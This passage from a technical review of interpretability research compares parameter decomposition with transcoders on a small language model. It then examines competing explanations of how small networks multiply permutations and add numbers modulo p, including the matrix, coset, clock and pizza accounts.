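Keeping only the components marked as needed therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. That is a considerable loss, though other methods may do no better. Earlier work replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, and the result was about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the original models may have used their training compute with different efficiency.

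The adversary caused much more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For scale, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded components therefore ruins the output. Some of this damage may be the harmless kind of noise described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

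An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how much the circuit found depends on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They first searched without the adversary for the components that matter for this prediction, and found only six, in two paths. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. With everything else removed, the six components gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. They also worked when "lady" replaced "princess".

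But when the adversary set the strengths of the other components, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 components, and with those the probability under attack was 0.443. So the six components are enough to produce the word, but the others do matter. Most of the circuits in earlier sections passed only the weaker test, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit at once.

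### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model. The cross-layer kind was used to trace the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose.

It isn't obvious how to count the units. A parameter component belongs to one matrix, and each MLP layer has two matrices. In this model, a component of an MLP matrix consists of 3,840 numbers, while a per-layer transcoder feature consists of 1,536 (two vectors of 768). Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods by active units per matrix or transcoder, by active units per reconstructed MLP layer, and by the total number of active parameters. With each method trained in its usual way, the parameter components added less loss at a given sparsity by all three measures.

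That comparison favours the components, because they are trained to minimise output divergence, while transcoders are normally trained to copy activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on output divergence, the components' overall advantage disappeared. With 16 active features, the best of these transcoders added 0.23 to the loss, against about 0.42 for the components. However, these transcoders did badly when the test conditions differed from those in training. Some had been trained on the model's original activations, some on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, and some with only one layer replaced at a time.

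| Method | Loss added in training conditions | Loss added in other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Parameter components | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues infer that transcoders trained on altered activations partly learn to correct one another's errors instead of imitating the MLP layers. That seems right, because a faithful copy of a layer should work on both original and altered activations. But the components had an advantage here too, since their training covers many different partial removals. A transcoder trained under a mixture of conditions would make the comparison fairer.

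To test interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several inputs on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The components scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on output divergence. To get this result, the researchers had to ignore importances below 0.1, which improved the scores drastically. The cutoff is reasonable because it hardly affects the decomposed model's predictions (the loss rises from 2.94 to 2.95).

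The clearest difference appeared when they varied the size of the decomposition. They trained versions with half, one, two and four times the original number of possible components, and each version used between about 6,500 and 7,000 of them. (This count includes every component active at least once per million tokens, a different rule from the one used for the 9,972 above.) In the transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The component count stayed nearly constant even though the frequency penalty rewards dividing a component into rarer ones.

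A second test of splitting is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of units in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. It was 57% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for parameter components. But when the researchers retrained the same parameter decomposition from other random starts, the average similarity between a component's write direction and its closest counterpart was only 0.48. Many components therefore don't have even one match above 0.5, so they can't have two.

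The retraining result counts against the idea that these are the network's true parts. Per-layer transcoders with the usual training reached an average of 0.81, although those trained on output divergence reached only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues consider agreement between runs less important than faithfulness, and they suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. This fits the view of Sharkey, a member of the group, that none of these is the true one.

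The comparison did not include neurons. Each column of $W_{out}$, together with the neuron that activates it, is already a rank-one component, and these components add up to $W_{out}$ exactly. One could run the same adversary on them and count how many the model needs at each token. Neurons have done well against learned features in recent work, so including them would make the comparison more demanding than using transcoders alone.

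### Attention spread over several heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query from the current token with a key from every earlier token by taking their dot product. Researchers have usually treated the head as the unit of analysis, but a parameter component can extend over all the heads in a layer, because its write direction has a segment for each head.

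If $u_c^h$ is the segment for head $h$, then the attention score between tokens with activations $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c\cdot x)\,\big(u_c^h\cdot u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x'),$$

where $c$ runs over the query components and $c'$ over the key components. (The formula leaves out a rotation that makes the middle factor depend on the distance between the tokens.) The score is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of components. If one pair has a middle factor of 4 in one head and 2 in another, removing its query component weakens the same behaviour in both heads. Ablating the first head would leave the behaviour in the second intact and also remove everything else the first head does.

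In the second layer of the model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query component and a key component that are active on nearly all tokens and interact most strongly at short distances, in several heads at once. Ablating this query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query components usually changed attention very little.

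This supports the claim that one computation is spread across several heads. Large weights in several heads would have been weaker evidence, because components extend over all heads by default. But the query component is very general. It also combines with a different key component to direct attention to earlier punctuation, so ablating it disrupts more than one behaviour.

A more specific example involves phrases like "it is" and "there are". A query component responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and it interacts strongly with two key components, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Nearly all of this interaction happens in two of the six heads. The components also explain why the heads often mistakenly attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

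Transcoders replace only the MLP layers, so the transcoders in this comparison give us no competing prediction about attention. But someone who treats attention heads as units, and thinks each head carries out its own separate computation, would not expect removing one rank-one piece to weaken the same behaviour in several heads.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a component really does one job, changing its write direction should change the result of that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. In the second MLP matrix of the third layer, they found six components that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They picked one and changed its write direction so that it strongly promotes the letter "o", which turns every emoticon into a surprised face. (Their main text describes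 replacing the old write direction, and their captions describe adding to it.)

The edit worked but had side effects, which they measured as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on other text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, training it both to predict "o" and to keep predictions on the surrounding tokens unchanged. With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit near the emoticons but a worse one in other text. With 947 examples, it had a better trade-off in both.

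The manual edit needed no examples of the desired behaviour, which could be useful when examples are hard to find. But it did need the decomposition, which takes a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that assigns importances has over 500 million parameters, several times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge choosing emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to them.

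The experiment confirms that a component can guide an edit, but not that components do this better than other units. One could change a neuron's column in $W_{out}$ in the same way, or use a transcoder feature to decide when to add the "o" direction. If these edits had smaller side effects at the same probability of "o", that would count against the components.

### New inputs and larger models

On the unusual input that the toy layer's dictionary got wrong, the two pieces of weight still added up to the right answer. Any set of components that adds up to the weights gives the right answer on every input, because together they are the network. So two people who divide the weights differently can't disagree about the output as long as they keep all the pieces. The substantive claim is that a particular small set of components is enough on a particular input, and the network that assigns importances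 could get this wrong on unfamiliar text.

There is little published evidence on this. The losses above were measured on text held out from training but drawn from the same collection. The "lady" example is one prompt. The test with altered activations is more relevant, since transcoders did much worse than components when their inputs changed, but it altered the model's internal state rather than the kind of text. For example, a direct test could decompose a model using English prose, then compare components, transcoders and neurons on computer code without retraining any of them.

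How well the method works in larger models is also uncertain. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method that ties pieces of weight to features in the activations, claims that in larger models an earlier decomposition, apparently the adversarial one, is uninterpretable and works poorly for editing. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation needed by looking only for the components that process chosen inputs and letting one large component handle everything else. For a four-layer model, they extracted the part that processes CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the published decomposition took. In a 12-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences and report negligible side effects on other inputs. Neither paper is an independent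 test of the adversarial method, because both evaluate their authors' own methods and Sharkey also worked on the adversarial one.

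## Two explanations of networks that multiply permutations

The two conflicting explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite are of networks trained to multiply permutations, that is, to combine two rearrangements into one. Two teams trained the same kind of small network on this task and reported different algorithms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that its neurons test whether the answer belongs to certain sets. Later work found that the two descriptions largely fit together and that both had left out part of the mechanism.

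### The task

A permutation of the numbers 1 to 5 sends each number to one of the five, with no two sent to the same number. There are 120 such permutations. Multiplying two permutations means applying the left one first and then the right one. Suppose the left one sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the right one swaps 2 and 5. Their product sends 1 to 5, because the left one sends 1 to 2 and the right one then sends 2 to 5. In the opposite order, the product sends 1 to 2.

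The network receives the two permutations as arbitrary labels and has to pick their product out of the 120. It has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the main experiments. Each neuron computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(L(a) + R(b)\big),$$

where $a$ is the left permutation, $b$ is the right one, and $L$ and $R$ are tables of numbers that the network learns. The neuron then adds $h$, times an output weight, to the score of each possible answer. After enough training, such networks get practically all 14,400 pairs right, including pairs they never saw in training.

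### Cosets and representations

A subgroup is a set of permutations that contains the product of any two of its members and the permutation that undoes each one. The 24 permutations that leave 1 in place are an example. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Multiplying these 24 on the right gives five cosets, one for each number that 1 can be sent to. Multiplying them on the left also gives five, one for each number that can be sent to 1.

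A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For instance, the six permutations of three numbers can move the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each is then a rotation or a reflection of the plane, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. The permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 is a rotation by 120 degrees:

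$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.87 \\ 0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sign representation assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates can be split, because they all leave the vector $(1, 1, 1)$ fixed. Separating out that direction leaves the two-dimensional representation that permutes the corners of the triangle. Similarly, the 5 × 5 shuffling matrices split to give the four-dimensional standard representation, which permutes five evenly spaced points. The permutations of five numbers have seven irreducible representations.

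### The matrix account

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network picks one or more irreducible representations and works in three steps. It looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the permutation that moves nothing, 0 for each swap and −1 for each rotation. The score is therefore highest when $c$ equals $ab$, which makes the two matrices cancel.

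They had good evidence. The input tables of their main network could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, the number that one 4 × 4 matrix and one sign require. The traces of the standard and sign representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation cut the prediction loss by 70%, as if the rest had been noise. The researchers also recovered the entries of $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden activations almost exactly. Deleting the part of the activations that carried the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that random guessing would give.

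The account doesn't explain how neurons that only add and apply a ReLU can multiply matrices. In the sign representation, $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1, so $|x - y| = 1 - xy$, and two ReLU neurons together can compute the absolute value. For 4 × 4 matrices, Chughtai and colleagues inferred from the result that the network multiplies them.

### A neuron whose inputs cancel

Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that deals with one question, whether the product sends 1 to 5. The product does so when the left permutation sends 1 to some number $k$ and the right permutation sends that same $k$ to 5. The neuron's tables are:

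| $k$ | $L$, if the left permutation sends 1 to $k$ | $R$, if the right permutation sends $k$ to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

In the example above, the left permutation sends 1 to 2 and the right one sends 2 to 5, so the neuron adds 2 and −2 and gets zero. In the opposite order, the permutation now on the left leaves 1 in place ($L = 4$) and the one now on the right leaves 5 in place ($R = 4$), so the neuron's activation is 8, and the product doesn't send 1 to 5.

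$L$ is constant on each coset of the permutations that fix 1, and $R$ is constant on each coset of those that fix 5. The permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset of both subgroups, and the two inputs cancel if and only if the product lies in this coset.

A single neuron can't reliably test whether the product sends 1 to 5, because the ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. Of the 25 combinations of $L$ and $R$, five sum to zero, ten give a positive sum and ten give a negative one. The neuron therefore outputs zero for 15 combinations, but the product sends 1 to 5 in only five of them. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active for the other ten, and the two together compute $|L + R|$. When either is active, it raises the scores of the permutations that don't send 1 to 5 relative to those that do. Similar neurons for all 25 pairs of numbers are enough to single out one permutation.

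### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

Any function that depends only on where a permutation sends 1 is a weighted sum of entries from the first row of its 5 × 5 shuffling matrix. That matrix splits into the standard representation and a constant. The five values of $L$ average zero, so its constant part is zero and $L$ lies entirely in the standard representation. A researcher looking for that representation in the neuron's weights will therefore find it whether or not the network uses matrices.

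The output scores also fit both accounts. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of elements it leaves in place, minus 1. So in the matrix account, the score of $c$ is the number of inputs that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus 1. For each such input, $ab$ and $c$ are in the same coset, such as the coset of permutations that send 1 to 5. Stander and colleagues therefore explain the traces as a count of shared cosets.

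Even the successful recovery of $\rho(ab)$ doesn't decide the matter. Let $P(a)$ be the shuffling matrix of $a$, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $a$ sends $i$ to $j$ and a 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(ab)_{15} = \sum_k P(a)_{1k}\,P(b)_{k5},$$

which is 1 exactly when the product lies in the shared coset. A network that tests membership in all 25 cosets thereby has all 25 entries of the product's matrix, and one can convert them into the standard representation.

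### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement disappears if both teams avoid the phrase "matrix multiplication". They can then agree that the hidden layer contains enough information to recover $\rho(ab)$, but still disagree about whether any part of the network multiplies entries of $\rho(a)$ by entries of $\rho(b)$ and adds up the results. The example neuron doesn't, because it only checks whether two numbers cancel. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of such multiplication, except for the sign representation.

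The accounts also make different predictions about single neurons. The coset account requires $L$ and $R$ to take only a few distinct values. The matrix account allows any weighted sum of matrix entries, including the trace, which isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one member. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five numbers for the one whose cosets best fitted each neuron. They divided the summed variance within the cosets by the total variance, so a perfect fit scores 0. Over 99% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below one millionth. They found the same for permutations of six numbers.

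Neurons for the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were of the same type but not identical, such as those that fix 1 and those that fix 2. The matrix account groups neurons by representation, which hides this difference. The coset account therefore described the behaviour of individual neurons correctly and more specifically than the matrix account did.

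Stander and colleagues then altered 128 trained networks, and each time accuracy changed as the coset account predicts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the alterations on 128 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. (This is not the Wu who worked on *AxBench*.) Because 53 is prime, the group in this task has only the two trivial subgroups, so the coset account cannot apply.

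| Alteration | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

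Accuracy moved in the same direction in both sets of networks. Taking the absolute value also reduced the prediction loss in both, which Stander and colleagues had presented as evidence against the matrix account. The alterations could have refuted the coset account, but passing these tests gave it little support. Interchange interventions have the same weakness.

### The structure both had missed

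Wu and colleagues found the missing piece by asking which weighted sums of matrix entries the neurons use. In the standard representation, permutations only ever move the five evenly spaced points onto one another. Suppose we pick a direction $v$ in the four-dimensional space and let $s_k$ be the position of point $k$ along it. A neuron for the question of whether the product sends $i$ to $j$ then has

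$$L = s_k \ \text{ if } a \text{ sends } i \text{ to } k, \qquad R = -s_k \ \text{ if } b \text{ sends } k \text{ to } j.$$

The example neuron has this form, with positions 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Wu and colleagues use the term "ρ-set" for a set of points that a representation only shuffles among themselves. Other representations have larger ρ-sets. For one group closely related to these permutations, the points that Wu and colleagues extracted from a trained network form an icosahedron.

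A neuron's input table has this form exactly when it is both a sum of entries from one irreducible representation and constant on cosets, so each earlier team had found one of the two properties. The new findings were that the output weights follow from the same points as the input tables, that there is a neuron for every pair of points, and that the direction $v$ is the same for every neuron.

These facts explain why the network gets the right answer. For the standard representation, a neuron's output weight (up to scale) is −0.8 for answers that send $i$ to $j$ and 0.2 for all others. Adding up all 25 neurons gives the answer $c$ the score

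$$S - \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_{k_i} - s_{m_i}\big),$$

where $a$ sends $i$ to $k_i$, and $m_i$ is the number that $b$ sends to the same place as $c$ sends $i$. $S$ doesn't depend on the permutations at all. If $c$ is the right answer, $k_i$ and $m_i$ are always equal and nothing is subtracted. Any wrong answer loses something. With the positions above, $S$ is 8 and the closest wrong answer scores 6, whichever two permutations one multiplies.

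The account also explains what happens when the absolute value replaces ReLU. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, and the $x/2$ terms cancel in the sum over neurons, so the replacement only doubles the useful signal.

It also solves a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues left open. Over 50 training runs, most networks used the sign and standard representations, and far fewer used a second four-dimensional representation, although it should have been just as easy to learn. The smallest set of points for this second representation has ten members instead of five, so it needs at least 100 neurons, while the standard representation needs 25. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them, but ranking them by dimension does not. The explanation accounts for these frequencies but did not predict them, because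 they were already known.

### An explanation that must save time

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, a method from earlier work by Jason Gross and colleagues. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program takes the network's weights and a description of how the network supposedly works, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the description is false. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs always gives a perfect guarantee, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the program faster.

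The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network's margin between the right answer and the closest wrong one is the same on every input, so one run is enough to find the margin. Next, the program uses the weights to calculate how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the idealised scores are 8 and 6 and no real score can be off by more than 0.9, the right answer gets at least 7.1 and every wrong answer at most 6.9. The program counts the inputs on which the right answer is guaranteed to score highest in this way.

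Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program took 0.75 seconds. The gap should widen for larger sets of permutations, because the time to check every pair grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the program's time grows with the square. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained from different random starts.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a program based on the coset account, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was 0% for every network. In the coset account, the two inputs cancel when the product lies in the shared coset, but the account doesn't specify how large their sum is otherwise, or how much the output weights differ, so the program had to use the worst case for both. This doesn't show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made the program more pessimistic than necessary,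 since turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement. They describe no corresponding program for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLUs as a black box and so offers no obvious shortcut.

The threefold gain in speed doesn't include the time spent finding the explanation. For each network, the researchers ran an automatic procedure several times to identify the representations and the points, then kept the result with the best guarantee. They also failed to get a useful guarantee for the prediction loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as on which answer it ranks highest.

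Still, the test combines two of the five questions for comparing accounts: whether an account agrees with the network and whether it takes less work to use. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because a false explanation would leave the idealised network too far from the real one, but a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation.

### The other 55 networks

A failed guarantee can mean that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof is too crude. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their explanation. The program guaranteed nothing for any of these. About ten others seemed to fit but received a weaker guarantee, so the proof was probably too crude for them.

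The 45 exceptions departed from the pattern in two ways. In some, the direction $v$ differed from neuron to neuron, so the margin could vary between inputs and a single run no longer covered every input. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests training had settled on a worse solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that those networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms. All 45 networks still multiply permutations correctly, and nobody has fully explained how.

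The older descriptions hold more widely. All 100 networks, including the 45 that the newer account does not fit, had neurons that were constant on cosets and belonged to a single representation. The newer account is much more detailed but true of only about half of these networks. It also failed to fit 48% of networks on permutations of four numbers and 78% on the even permutations of five. The claim that networks multiply permutations by this method is therefore false in general, although the evidence for it is unusually strong in many individual networks.

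### Clocks and pizzas

In networks that add numbers modulo some $p$, by contrast, two algorithms that look much alike give different outputs. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. For example, ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. Rotation matrices are a representation of this kind of addition, and Chughtai and colleagues generalised this algorithm to get their matrix account.

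Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in $\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, which the attention step of a transformer can supply. When they fixed the attention so that it treated both numbers alike, the network averaged the points. The average of the points for 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The average for 7 and 6, which also make 1, is at 195 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum lie on one such line, so the network has to identify the line closest to the average, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. It can do this with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, which doubles the angle and gives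 the same result on opposite sides of the centre.

The weakness of the pizza algorithm is that the average may lie close to the centre, where all the lines meet. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, the two algorithms give the answer $c$ the scores

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

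The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. For a 12-hour clock, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

A pizza with one circle can't compute 1 + 7, because the two points are opposite each other and their average is the centre. The average for 2 + 8 is also the centre, so the pizza can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair is rarely opposite on all of them.

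Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59. When they reduced the network with fixed attention to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. An ordinary transformer got every sum right with three.

A second test measured slopes, meaning how much the output changes when each input vector changes slightly. If a network averages its two inputs, a small change to either vector should have the same effect. The similarity between the two sets of slopes was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the ordinary one. As the researchers increased the strength of attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks may combine the two algorithms on different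 circles. But only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers on circles by the researchers' criterion, and far fewer of the deeper ones did, so many networks were neither clocks nor pizzas in the original sense.

### One family at a higher level

By 2024, closely related tasks seemed to have at least three unrelated explanations. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, and that this algorithm extends the idea of a coset.

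Their starting point is that a neuron in any of these networks responds to its input as a wave. Suppose that a neuron's response to the number $a$ is $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/66)$ in a network that adds modulo 66. It responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and 18, and to every other multiple of 6, and these numbers form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, no such coset exists. The corresponding wave, $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/67)$, gives 1 for 0, 0.996 for 6, 0.98 for 12 and 0.96 for 18. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers like this an approximate coset. Its members aren't equivalent, but the neuron treats them as similar. (The neurons that Llama uses for addition also respond to numbers at regular intervals.)

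The rest of the algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and a remainder of 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both cosets. Similarly, the neurons of each frequency add support to the outputs in an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the correct answer gets the most support when the network sums over the frequencies.

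McCracken and colleagues prove that a few frequencies are enough. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by more than 0.1 per frequency when the modulus is 59. A modulus of 5,900 requires eight frequencies for the same guarantee. The number of frequencies in the networks they trained also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

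At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are the same. Both place the numbers on several circles, use each circle to favour a group of nearby answers, and add up the results. They differ in how they combine the two inputs on one circle, and therefore in their scores. The abstract algorithm doesn't specify that step, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will perform poorly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The clock and pizza accounts do specify it, and they lead to different predictions. By Sun and Toneva's definition, the two are not equivalent, because a network that implements one need not implement the other.

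Two researchers who disagree about whether a particular network is a clock or a pizza therefore have a substantive dispute, and they can settle it by checking the network's scores for pairs like 1 and 7. If they agree about the scores but disagree about whether clocks and pizzas are "the same algorithm", they can resolve this by saying which level they mean. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a queue or a linked list.

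Some of the evidence for unification is less sensitive than it looks. One comparison holds $b$ at 5 and shows that, after adjusting for frequency, neurons from a clock, a pizza and a network without attention respond to $a$ with the same kind of wave. But with $b$ fixed, $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)$ are both waves in $a$, so a neuron that receives the sum of the angles and one that receives the two inputs separately would look alike. Telling them apart requires varying both inputs.

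The idea of approximate cosets also changes how to interpret the control experiment with addition modulo 53. Wu and colleagues were right that the exact coset account can't apply there. But if those networks use approximate cosets, they may have responded to the alterations as the permutation networks did because the two mechanisms are related. The alterations would then be evidence for the broader account, though they still couldn't distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

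The unification is still a conjecture for permutations. McCracken and colleagues proved their results for modular addition and point out that the cosets Stander and colleagues found are a special case of approximate cosets. They propose testing whether the same abstract algorithm describes networks trained on other kinds of group multiplication.
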